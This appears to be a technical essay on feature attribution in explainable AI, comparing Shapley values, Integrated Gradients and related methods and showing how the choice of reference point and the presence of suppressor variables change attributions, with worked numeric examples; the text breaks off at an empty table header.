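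Conditional attributions have a different problem for a user who wants facts about the data, because they depend on which features the analyst includes. Chen and colleagues used data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, body mass index received credit and the importance of the other features fell. If $f = x_1$ and the analyst adds one exact copy of $x_1$ that the model doesn't use, $x_1$ receives half the credit. With nine copies it receives a tenth, although neither the model nor the information available to it has changed.

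### The split in recent work

Both versions are still in use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, widely used software for explaining tree models, use the marginal version by default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as having become standard. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional version, warns that marginal values are misleading when features are highly dependent. A published "SHAP value" may therefore be either quantity unless the paper names the value function.

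Other recent papers argue that both versions fall short for causal questions about the world. *FADO* (2026) points out that Janzing and colleagues' causal argument concerns the model's inputs and treats them as if they didn't affect one another. But a higher income may increase an applicant's savings. The marginal version ignores this effect, while the conditional version can't distinguish it from an effect of savings on income. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) also criticizes the marginal version for breaking the dependence between features and the conditional version for what it calls "causal reversion".

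*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) had already proposed a third value function, which uses causal knowledge about the features. Its value is the model's average output when an intervention sets the features in $S$ and is allowed to affect the other features. Take $f = x_1$ again, with a correlation of 0.8 and the input (1, 1). If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 raises the expected $x_1$ to 0.8, and the attributions are (0.6, 0.4). The 0.4 is entirely an indirect effect, since $x_2$ influences the output only through $x_1$. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or if they have a common cause, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the attributions are (1, 0). All three cases are compatible with the same model and data, so an analyst who wants this kind of explanation must learn the causal relations from another source.

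## The view that the reference is part of the question

Chen and colleagues advised users to choose between marginal and conditional attributions according to what they want to learn. Other researchers apply the same thinking to the reference point. They consider "Why did this applicant score 16?" incomplete, because it could mean "Why 16 rather than 21, like the average applicant?" or "Why 16 rather than 19, like someone the lender approved?" These questions have different correct answers, and the choice of reference point specifies which one is meant. Attributions that satisfy completeness already involve such a comparison, since they add up to the difference between two outputs.

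On a linear function, you can get any list of attributions by choosing a suitable reference. If the reference is part of the question, these lists don't conflict, because each answers a different question, though most of those questions aren't worth asking. The result would be alarming if only one list could be correct.

### Contrastive explanations

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on a 2019 review of the social sciences by Miller, who found that people explain events to each other by contrasting them with something else. A fire, for example, needs both oxygen and a spark. Someone who asks why a barn burned down last night and not the night before wants to hear about the spark, because there was oxygen on both nights. But in a chamber where sparks are constant and there is normally no oxygen, the explanation for a fire is the leak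 that let air in.

Sarpong and Commey use a function with the same structure, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where we can read $x_1$ as oxygen and $x_2$ as the spark. With the reference (0, 0), both features rise together from 0 to 1. The slope in each direction equals the value of the other feature, which averages 1/2 along the path, so Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2). With the reference (1, 0), only the spark changes. The slope in its direction is 1 throughout, so the attributions are (0, 1). The output is 0 at both references, so the attributions sum to 1 in both cases and only their division changes. Baseline Shapley gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients for both references.

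Sarpong and Commey's survey classifies attribution methods by five choices: the reference, the value function, the path from reference to input, the distribution of perturbations for methods that alter the input at random, and the rule by which methods such as LRP pass a quantity through the layers. The reference determines what the input is compared with, but two methods with the same reference can still differ in the other four choices.

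### References that the user chooses

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, apply the contrastive idea to Shapley values. They read the result of random-baseline Shapley as an average of the answers to many separate comparisons. They want the person who receives the explanation to choose the references, instead of leaving the choice to the software. Their procedure has three steps:

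1. Formulate a question that specifies one or more relevant references.
2. Draw references from that group and approximate the Shapley values for each one.
3. Summarise the results and their uncertainty.

As an example of relevance, they imagine software that gives a student's work a B+. They would compare that work with work that received an A−, the next grade up, and not with all the submissions.

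Merrick and Taly also describe a model that recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are male and good at lifting. If 1 stands for yes, this is the function $x_1 x_2$ again, and a man who lifts well has the input (1, 1). In their imaginary population, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't and 10% are women who don't. The first three rows of the table follow from the function, and the last two are averages over references, which Merrick and Taly report.

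| This man compared with | Attribution of being male | Attribution of lifting |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who doesn't lift well | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A woman who lifts well | 1 | 0 |
| A man who doesn't lift well | 0 | 1 |
| All applicants | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All four combinations equally | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Being male contributes little to the difference between this man and the average applicant, because nine out of ten applicants are men. Merrick and Taly, like Sundararajan and Najmi, consider such unequal attributions for a symmetric function a flaw, but the number is misleading only if it is read as evidence about discrimination. For detecting discrimination, it is more useful to compare him with a woman who lifts equally well, and that comparison attributes the whole difference to being male.

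They also explain a refusal by a model trained on LendingClub data. The model gave a high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, which is too high if the lender accepts 15% of applications.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants (average risk 0.14) | Compared with accepted applicants (average risk 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
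| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Merrick and Taly conclude that the usual comparison with all applicants would wrongly suggest that credit score, income and debt were unimportant for the refusal. But part of the change is automatic, because the difference to be explained grows from 0.14 to 0.23 and some attributions have to rise. Accepted applicants also tend to have favourable values in every feature the model uses, since those values helped get them accepted. On a linear function with independent features, restricting the references to accepted applicants can never make a feature's mean less favourable. The second column therefore shows how far this applicant falls short of the accepted group, which isn't the same as showing which features led to the refusal.

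### One refusal and several references

The lender's linear score is a clearer example. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score above 18, so it refuses the applicant at (4, 3), who scores 16. As before, income and years in the job are independent, with incomes spread evenly from 20,000 to 80,000 and years from 0 to 12.

| Reference | Score | Income | Tenure | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
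| Average applicant, (5, 6) | 21 | −2 | −3 | Why is the score below average? |
| Narrowly approved applicant, (6, 2) | 19 | −4 | 1 | Why did this person get the loan instead? |
| Another narrowly approved applicant, (4, 6) | 19 | 0 | −3 | The same question about someone else |
| Average approved applicant, (5.59, 7.17) | 23.35 | −3.17 | −4.17 | How does the applicant differ from a typical borrower? |

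The refused applicant falls short of the average applicant mainly in tenure. Compared with the narrowly approved applicant at (6, 2), however, tenure counts in the refused applicant's favour and income accounts for more than the whole gap. A lender that sends out the first explanation would lead the applicant to blame a short time in the job. The approval threshold plays no part in that explanation, so it doesn't explain the refusal. An applicant who scores 19 is also below average but gets the loan.

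Using a narrowly approved applicant as the reference takes the threshold into account but doesn't settle which feature mattered. The applicants at (6, 2) and (4, 6) both score 19 but lead to opposite conclusions. "Why refused rather than approved?" specifies the alternative outcome, but infinitely many inputs have that outcome. Izzo and colleagues' fairness condition is one way to choose among them, though a refused applicant might prefer to be compared with a colleague who got the loan.

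Averaging over all possible references can also hide large attributions, because those with opposite signs cancel. Merrick and Taly explain a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The average attribution was 47 for temperature and only 3 for the hour of the day, yet the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value for more than 60% of the individual references. It raised the prediction relative to some reference hours and lowered it relative to others. With a sample of 100 references, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's average attribution ran from −36 to 15, so even its sign was uncertain.

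Their remedy is to look at the spread of the attributions and to group references that give similar results. They tried this on a highly educated person whom a model rated unlikely to earn more than $50,000. The attribution for education averaged −0.01 overall, but −0.47 in a group with 2% of the references and 0.08 in another with 28%. Grouping reveals comparisons that the overall average hides, but the algorithm forms the groups from the attributions, so an analyst still has to work out who is in each group and whether anyone would ask for that comparison.

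The same prediction shows how an irrelevant reference can skew attributions. When Merrick and Taly drew each feature's value uniformly at random from its whole range, capital gains received nearly all the credit, −0.79. The person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of people in the data. A uniform draw is almost never exactly zero, so the method compared the person with an imaginary population in which nearly everyone has capital gains.

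### Practice in geoscience

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, illustrate the choice of reference with a small neural network trained on 70 climate simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 and tested on another ten. The network takes a 10,512-pixel map of one year's surface temperatures and predicts that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. This averaging largely removes natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For one simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4 °C, and the researchers explained this prediction with four references.

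| Reference map | Output at the reference | Sum of attributions | Where the attributions are largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

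The Himalayas are important in the comparison with the nineteenth century but not in the comparison with zero, and the reverse is true for much of the deep tropics. Mamalakis and colleagues used both Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks, and got almost identical maps whenever the two methods had the same reference. The differences between the rows therefore come from the references. Mamalakis and colleagues think the methods probably agree so closely because the network is simple and the task is nearly linear.

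They regard this dependence as useful because scientists can ask several questions about one prediction by changing the baseline. They also report that geoscience papers typically don't discuss the baseline. It is easy to overlook in methods such as gradient times input and LRP, which normally measure from zero without requiring the user to choose a reference. Comparing their results with attributions from another reference can make a difference between questions look like a difference between methods.

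In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that this is a main reason attribution methods disagree. They simulated a target $X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, where $X_2$ has a mean of 2, and trained a network to predict it. If the network fits perfectly and an input has $X_2 = 2$, the attribution to $X_2$ is 2 with a reference of zero and 0 with a reference at the mean.

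Mamalakis and colleagues limit their advice to regression, where the output is a quantity such as temperature. For classification, they think a single uninformative baseline should suffice, because the classes already define the alternatives. The lender's example counts against this exception. The class "approved" is fixed in advance, but the explanation still depends on which of the two narrowly approved applicants we compare with. An alternative class tells us which other output to consider, but we still need to choose an input for the comparison.

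In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (August 2026), Higgs, Jones and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos defined by three equations from 1963. They then applied the formula for each kind of attribution to the true equations instead of the network. Gradient times input and two versions of LRP closely matched their counterpart from the equations, and so did Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the system's mean state as the reference. The correlations between attribution sizes were 0.86 to 0.99. When Higgs and colleagues compared either group with the other group's counterpart, the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33.

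Higgs and colleagues conclude that the methods' results are answers to distinct questions, not approximations of one true explanation. Their result supports this, but it follows partly from the study's design. Each counterpart uses the same formula as the methods it is meant to match, so those methods should match it on any network that reproduces the equations well. The groups also differ in both their reference and how they use the model's slopes, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement would disappear with a shared reference.

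### Neural operators and language models

In other fields the reference is part of the definition of the attribution. A neural operator is a network whose input and output are whole functions, such as the temperature at every point of a metal plate now and a minute later. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, explain the output at one chosen point. They write $u_0$ for the input function, $\bar{u}$ for the baseline function and $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ for the network, and divide the difference

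$$\hat{\mathcal{F}}(u_0)(x) - \hat{\mathcal{F}}(\bar{u})(x)$$

among the regions of the input. Here $x$ is the chosen point in space. Stiller and colleagues note that the quantity they divide depends on the point, the input and the baseline, although they leave all three out of the notation to keep it short. An attribution map that someone publishes without the baseline therefore lacks one of the three things needed to interpret it.

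Heat flow, one of their test cases, shows why. The equation is linear, so the later temperature at a point is a weighted sum of the initial temperatures, and the common formula applies. Each region's attribution is its weight times $u_0 - \bar{u}$, its initial temperature minus the baseline. With a baseline of 0 °C, every region of a warm plate contributes positively. If the baseline is the plate's average temperature, cooler regions contribute negatively, and the map shows which regions made the point warmer or cooler than if the whole plate had started at that average.

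Researchers who trace circuits inside language models often take their reference from a contrasting prompt. The features are the model's internal activations, and each reference value is the same activation on the other prompt. Attribution patching, a widely used shortcut, multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which is the common formula with a gradient in place of the weight. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Italy. An activation that is equal on both prompts receives zero, even if the model needs it to recognise that the question is about capitals. With a reference of zero, the same activation could receive a lot of credit. The contrasting prompt is good for finding out how the model distinguishes France from Italy, but it would leave out much of how the model answers questions about capitals.

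### Convenient references

If every reference is legitimate, an interested party can pick one that gives a convenient answer. Suppose the moving company, whose model recommends no women, compares each applicant only with others of the same sex, which sounds reasonable. Sex would never differ from its reference value, so its attribution would be zero in every explanation, even though every attribution would be calculated correctly.

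The company can't do this if it has to fix one reference group for everyone in advance. If the group is the whole population of applicants, sex receives −0.25 in each refused woman's explanation. Even if the company chose only men as references, sex would still receive −0.28 in the women's explanations, though it would receive zero in the men's.

But fixing the reference in advance isn't enough, because the rule about comparing people of the same sex could also be fixed in advance. Someone has to judge whether the rule suits the purpose, and the lender, the applicant and a regulator may disagree about the purpose. Using a single reference for everyone also gives up the freedom to ask different questions about the same prediction, which is much of what this view offers.

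Another difficulty is that people seldom state a contrast. Merrick and Taly leave the choice of reference to the person who receives the explanation, but a refused applicant usually gets an explanation the lender has already prepared. The applicant may not know that a choice exists, or which comparison would be informative. Showing explanations for several references would help, though it would give the applicant more to interpret.

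Researchers can at least report which reference they used. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the attribution as the only correct one. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, in three parts:

- The question: the model and the output to be explained, what counts as a feature, and the reference point or distribution.
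- The method: the value function, the path or sampling scheme, the properties that the method satisfies, and the size of any approximation error.
- The evidence: a check that the attributions depend on what the model has learned, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known problems that apply.

Their example of a completed checklist concerns a model that predicts loan defaults from 14 features. It lists 1,000 samples from the training data as the references and includes a warning that income and the ratio of debt to income have a correlation of 0.71. Another researcher could use this information to repeat the calculation and see that the comparison is with the average applicant in the training data. The example gives no reason for wanting that comparison, and the checklist doesn't require one. Researchers could complete all ten items and still answer a question that is of no use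 to the people affected. The checklist is also only a proposal, and researchers could still try several references and report the most convenient one.

The reference may also be an input outside the training and test data. Mamalakis and colleagues' zero map is one example, so the network's output there is an extrapolation. The Lorenz system would stay at the point where all three variables are zero if it started exactly there, but its normal motion never reaches that point. Higgs and colleagues add that a mean state may not be physically possible either. The answer to "Why 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C?" therefore depends partly on how the network responds to a map unlike any it was trained on.

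Using a real applicant or a simulated year as the reference makes the comparison more sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem. Higgs and colleagues warn that even a path between two physically possible states can pass through impossible ones. Sometimes the most relevant reference is missing from the data. Merrick and Taly's population includes no women who lift well, yet comparison with such a woman best reveals the discrimination. We know the moving company's formula, so we can be sure it would reject her. If the model were a neural network trained on that population, its output for her would be an extrapolation, and an auditor would have to choose between the most relevant reference and one represented in the data.

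## The view that attributions should follow the relation between feature and target

In all the views so far, attributions explain the model's output. They divide the lender's score, for example, whether or not it predicts who repays. But people often read an explanation as information about the world. A doctor who learns that a diagnosis depended on a patient's blood pressure will probably conclude that blood pressure is related to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that current attribution methods don't justify such conclusions. These methods regularly give credit to features unrelated to the target, which is the quantity the model has learned to predict.

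If this view is right, agreement between methods is weak evidence that their attributions are correct, because Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and the Taylor expansion can all give the same misleading attributions on a linear model.

### Features that only cancel noise

Suppose a blood marker rises with a disease, but its level also varies between healthy people for harmless reasons. The measured value is $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ is the part due to the disease and $d$ is the harmless part. A second measurement, $x_2 = d$, captures the harmless part alone. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and have a mean of zero, the model

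$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

predicts the target $s$ perfectly. On its own, $x_2$ reveals nothing about the disease, but without it the model could not remove $d$ from the marker. A feature of this kind is called a suppressor variable.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model corrects for sex, but a clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

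For a patient with $s = 2$ and $d = 1$, the input is (3, 1) and the output is 2. From a reference of zero, which is also the average patient here, all three methods give the attributions (3, −1), so the suppressor receives a nonzero attribution. It also receives one from conditional Shapley values, which are (1.75, 0.25) if $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed with a variance of 1, because learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ improves the estimate of $s$ from 1.5 to 2.

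Haufe and colleagues want a method to assign importance to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property. Unlike the dummy property, it requires zero attribution for features that are unrelated to the target even if the function depends on them. It is only a necessary condition, since it doesn't specify how much credit the remaining features should get.

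### Studies of suppressor variables

In a study that first came out in 2021, Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested attribution methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels that belonged to one of two classes. The class affected one patch in the upper left and another in the lower left. A random disturbance, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left patch and a third patch in the upper right. The upper right patch therefore gave no information about the class by itself, but a classifier could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left patch. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate at the highest strength.

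SHAP, LRP, DTD, the classifier's weights and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, all gave importance to the upper right patch. In the dataset the researchers show, some methods, including LRP, gave it more importance than the lower left patch, which contained the signal without the disturbance. The researchers scored each method by how reliably it ranked pixels related to the class above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME stayed at about 0.6. Pattern, which measures the covariance between each feature and the model's output, was among the methods that came close to 1.

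This ranking isn't surprising, because the researchers counted a pixel as important if it was associated with the class, and the best methods calculate such associations. As in the comparisons of marginal and conditional Shapley values, the researchers scored the methods against one side's definition of importance. The benchmark is more informative about the size of the problem than about which method is best, because it shows that suppressors can receive a lot of credit even when the model is simple and accurate.

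*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives results for a classification problem with two features. The first feature is the class, coded as −1 or 1, plus noise, and the second is only noise. The two noise terms are normally distributed with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible linear classifier gives the features weights proportional to 1 and $-c\,\sigma_1 / \sigma_2$, so it uses the second feature whenever the noise terms are correlated.

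The suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature. With $c = -0.8$, $\sigma_1^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 0.15$, and with the weights scaled to a length of 1, the informative feature's weight is about 0.44 and the suppressor's is about 0.90. Part of this difference comes from the suppressor's small spread. Measured from the average input, the suppressor's typical contribution is about 0.35, which is still more than half of the informative feature's 0.62.

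Most of the methods they analysed gave credit to the suppressor. The same division appears in the simpler model $x_1 - x_2$, where $s$ and $d$ are again normally distributed with variance 1.

| Method | What it measures | Result for $x_2$ at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the model | −1 |
| Marginal Shapley value | Contribution relative to the average patient | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | Contribution relative to zero | −1 |
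| Conditional Shapley value | Change in expected output as features become known | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Rise in mean squared error after shuffling the feature | 2 |
| Pattern | Covariance with the output | 0 |
| FIRM | Spread of the average output across values of the feature | 0 |

Pattern and FIRM give $x_2$ zero because they measure each feature on its own, and $x_2$ alone doesn't change the expected output. The conditional Shapley value is 0.25 because it also includes what $x_2$ adds once $x_1$ is known.

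### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues also make a claim that would rule out any remedy based on the reference point. They write that Integrated Gradients gives the suppressor a nonzero attribution whatever the baseline, as long as the baseline differs from the input. In their preprint, which carries the notice of the conference proceedings, the formula behind this claim contains squares. In the notation used here, it is

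$$\tfrac{1}{2} w_j \bigl(x_j^2 - x_j'^2\bigr).$$

The printed formula can't be right for a linear model, where the slope is constant and Integrated Gradients gives $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$. The formula also violates completeness. For the patient at (3, 1) and a reference of zero, it gives 4.5 and −0.5, which add up to 4, but the output rises by 2.

The correct formula gives the suppressor zero attribution whenever $x'_2 = x_2$, even if the reference differs from the input in $x_1$. The claim is therefore false as stated, but a weaker version is true. Because $d$ varies from patient to patient, a constant reference, such as a black image or an average patient, matches $x_2$ only for patients with that value and gives the suppressor credit for nearly everyone else. To remove this credit for every patient, the reference has to change with the patient's own $d$.

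### PatternAttribution

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues had already proposed a reference of this kind in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). They argued that a method for explaining deep networks should at least work on a linear model, and that several popular methods, including LRP, do not explain linear models correctly. Their alternative, PatternAttribution, is DTD with a root point derived from the data, and is the version of DTD that was unaffected in the input-shift experiment.

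For a linear model without a constant, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the covariance of each feature with the target $y$. This gives the direction in which the features move when the target changes.
2. Scale this direction so that one step along it changes the model's output by 1: $a = \text{cov}(x, y) / (w \cdot \text{cov}(x, y))$.
3. Move back from the input along $a$ until the output is zero. The root point is $\tilde{x} = x - a\,(w \cdot x)$.

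This is the same construction as for the other DTD rules, with $a$ as the direction of movement, so feature $i$ receives $w_i a_i f(x)$.

In the example, the target is $s$. Its covariance with $x_1$ is the variance of $s$, and its covariance with $x_2$ is zero, so $a = (1, 0)$. The root point is

$$(s + d,\ d) - s\,(1, 0) = (d, d),$$

which is (1, 1) for our patient. It represents a patient with the same harmless variation but no disease. The marker accounts for the whole difference between them, and the attributions are (2, 0).

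| Reference for the patient at (3, 1) | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| Nearest root, (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| PatternAttribution's root, (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

The three methods agree within each row, so a user can remove the suppressor's credit by changing the reference without changing the method. Using DTD does not by itself remove that credit, because DTD with the nearest root assigns half of the credit to the suppressor.

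The positive-weight rule also gives (2, 0) here, but only because the weight of $x_2$ happens to be negative. If the harmless part lowers the marker instead, so that $x_1 = s - d$, the best model is $x_1 + x_2$. A patient with $s = 2$ and $d = 1$ then has the input (1, 1), and the positive-weight rule gives each feature 1, while PatternAttribution still gives (2, 0).

Like the nearest-root rule, PatternAttribution has the drawback that its attributions on a linear model depend on the input only through the output. A patient with $s = 2$ and $d = 10$ has the input (12, 10) but receives the same explanation as the patient at (3, 1). Wilming, Budding and colleagues similarly observed in their benchmark that PatternAttribution's maps for individual images hardly resembled the images and closely matched its average map for the whole dataset.

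The method also needs training data whose covariances match those of the population where doctors will use the model. In a deep network, it learns a separate direction for each unit, as *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes. Each unit then has its own root point, so there may again be no single reference input for the whole network.

### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes PatternLocal, a method for nonlinear models. It fits a linear approximation to the model around the input, for example with LIME, and calculates the approximation's output for the training data. A feature's importance is its covariance with this output, divided by the output's variance plus a constant that keeps the result stable. Both the covariance and the variance give more weight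 to examples near the input. These importances generally do not satisfy completeness.

Their example has three features, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the target is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. A model can recover the target from

$$(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2,$$

so $x_3$ is a suppressor. Gjølbye and colleagues derive an importance of exactly zero for $x_3$, for any weighting that depends only on the distance from the input. However, their derivation uses the covariances of the whole population, and weighting the data changes them.

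In the two-feature model, the importances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0 when all the data are weighted equally. They become 0.67 and −0.33 if the weights fall off with distance like a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The features hardly vary together in a small round neighbourhood, so the data there contain little information about the disturbance they share. An analyst who wants a more local explanation therefore loses some protection against suppressors. The protection can still work well in practice, since a simulation of the three-feature example gave $x_3$ an importance close to zero.

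They also tested the method on brain scans to which researchers had added artificial lesions. A network classified the lesions by shape with over 90% accuracy. PatternLocal and LIME worked with patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels. The table gives two error measures, both better when lower, for all importance values and for only those above 0.9 (the maximum is 1). "Distance" is how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, and "outside" is the share of importance that lies outside them.

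| Method | Distance, all | Outside, all | Distance, above 0.9 | Outside, above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.969 | 0.102 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.894 | 0.166 | 0.538 |

Over all values, PatternLocal was barely better than LIME and clearly worse than Integrated Gradients. Above the threshold, it had the smallest distance of the nine methods tested. Gjølbye and colleagues consider the thresholded comparison more realistic, because people often look only at the most important regions. But even then, 83% of PatternLocal's importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients, whose results varied much more from scan to scan.

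PatternLocal did better on artificial images of simple shapes, where it clearly outperformed the other attribution methods on both nonlinear tasks. On the harder version of one task, however, simple edge detectors did as well or better. The researchers tuned every method with adjustable settings by using images where they knew the true locations of the lesions or shapes. A doctor with real scans doesn't know these locations, so users may get worse results than the published ones.

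### Formal criteria for correctness

Haufe and colleagues see suppressor variables as a symptom of a wider problem. Researchers usually design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards, so "important" ends up meaning whatever the algorithm measures. Haufe and colleagues accept properties such as the dummy property as useful checks, but these properties don't establish that an explanation is correct for any particular purpose.

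They want researchers to start with what users need to know and turn it into a formal problem with a definite answer. Researchers should design a method only after that, then analyse it mathematically and test it on data where the answer is known. Improvements in other qualities, such as robustness, would come last.

They give three examples of what people may want to know. A regulator asks whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a physician asks whether a clinical model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer asks which features the model doesn't need. In their view, no single explanation can answer all three.

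Suppose an aptitude test gives men higher scores than equally able women, and a hiring model uses sex to correct for this bias. A regulator could mistake the attribution to sex for evidence of discrimination. The size of the attribution can't show whether the model discriminates, because sex could have the same attribution in a model that does.

This proposal goes further than reporting the reference as part of the question. A researcher could state the reference clearly and still be unable to show that the resulting attributions help the regulator. A formal problem would let researchers show that a method fails.

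Their own criterion has difficulties with nonlinear models, though. In Gjølbye and colleagues' example, the target is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. If the disturbance is removed, $x_1 = s_1$ and $x_2 = s_2$. Knowing $x_1$ alone then doesn't help predict the target, because $s_2$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and knowing $x_2$ alone doesn't help either. Neither feature is associated with the target by itself, so a method with the statistical association property couldn't give credit to either, although together they determine the target.

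Requiring only that a feature be informative in combination with others would solve this problem but would also readmit suppressors, since $x_2 = d$ is informative once $x_1 = s + d$ is known. An analyst can separate the two cases only by knowing how the data arise and which features contain the signal. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant information may lie in the dependencies between features, and leave a definition for such cases to future work. The criterion is therefore convincing for the linear examples, but it can't serve as a general test of which features should receive attribution.

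### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Critics of this view can reply that an attribution of zero to $x_2$ is misleading as a description of how the model calculates, because the model does use $x_2$. If a nurse enters 4 instead of 1 for our patient, the output drops from 2 to −1. A developer who saw the zero and deleted $x_2$ from the formula would get 3 instead of 2.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues concede that knowing a feature's influence on the output is useful, for example when debugging a model. But they think analysing a model without the distribution of its training data is insufficient, because correlated features can't vary independently in reality. Haufe and colleagues even question what it means for such a model to "use" a feature, since its output is statistically independent of $x_2$.

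Each side is right about a different change. If $d$ rises by 1 in a real patient, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rise by 1 and the output stays the same. If only the number in the $x_2$ field rises by 1, the output falls by 1. Janzing and colleagues' distinction between a person's features and the numbers entered into the model applies here too.

The disagreement is clearest when we apply the same model to different data. Suppose $x_1$ is a household's income, $x_2$ is its spending, and the target is $x_1 - x_2$, where the two features are independent and have equal variance. The best model is again $x_1 - x_2$, but both features are now informative. At (3, 1), PatternAttribution has $a = (0.5, -0.5)$ and a root of (2, 2), so the attributions are (1, 1) instead of (2, 0), although the function, input and output are the same as for the patient. Someone who wants to explain the function will object to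 this change, but someone who wants to understand the disease or the household needs it, because $x_2$ has a different role in each.

An explanation that follows the data can also hide a defect in the model. Suppose the medical model corrects for only half of the harmless variation and computes $x_1 - 0.5x_2$. Its output for our patient is 2.5, although the true value is 2. PatternAttribution gives (2.5, 0), which attributes the whole output to the marker, including the 0.5 that comes from the harmless variation. With a reference of zero, the attributions are (3, −0.5), and a developer who knows that the second value should be −1 can see the mistake.

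The attributions (3, −1) and (2, 0) do not contradict each other once their references are stated. In the second, $x_2$ receives zero because the patient and the reference have the same value for it, but the model's output may still depend on $x_2$.

But a researcher who wants to know whether $x_2$ is related to the disease would not learn this from the attributions (2, 0). PatternAttribution needs the covariance between $x_2$ and the disease to calculate the reference, so the researcher could look at that covariance directly, without a model or an attribution method.

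## Whether a shared reference point brings agreement on nonlinear models

For a linear function, the methods give the same attributions once they share a reference point, because each feature has the same slope everywhere. In a nonlinear model, the slopes vary from point to point, so the attributions also depend on where each method measures the slopes.

### Edges, diagonals and single points

With two features, the reference point $x'$ and the input $x$ are opposite corners of a rectangle. Each of the other two corners takes one feature's value from $x$ and the other's from $x'$. With $d$ features, the rectangle becomes a box with $2^d$ corners. Baseline Shapley values use the model's outputs at the corners, Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients along the diagonal from $x'$ to $x$, and a single Taylor expansion uses the gradient only at $x'$. DTD expands each neuron around its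 own root point, which may lie outside the box.

The Shapley value is also an average over paths, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out. Each ordering of the features is a walk along the edges of the box from $x'$ to $x$, and there are $d!$ such walks. When feature $i$ switches, the output changes by $x_i - x'_i$ times the average slope along that edge. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and the Taylor expansion therefore all have the form

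$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\, s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is an average slope in the direction of feature $i$. They differ only in the points that they average over.

This limits how far the methods can disagree. If the slope for a feature stays between two values throughout the box, all three methods must give that feature an attribution between those two values times $x_i - x'_i$. For example, in the lender's score with the extra term, $2x_1 + x_2 + x_1 x_2 + 5$, the slope for income is $2 + x_2$. Between the reference applicant (5, 2) and the applicant at (4, 3), this slope ranges from 4 to 5, and income changes by −1.

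| Method | Attribution of income | Attribution of tenure | Sum |
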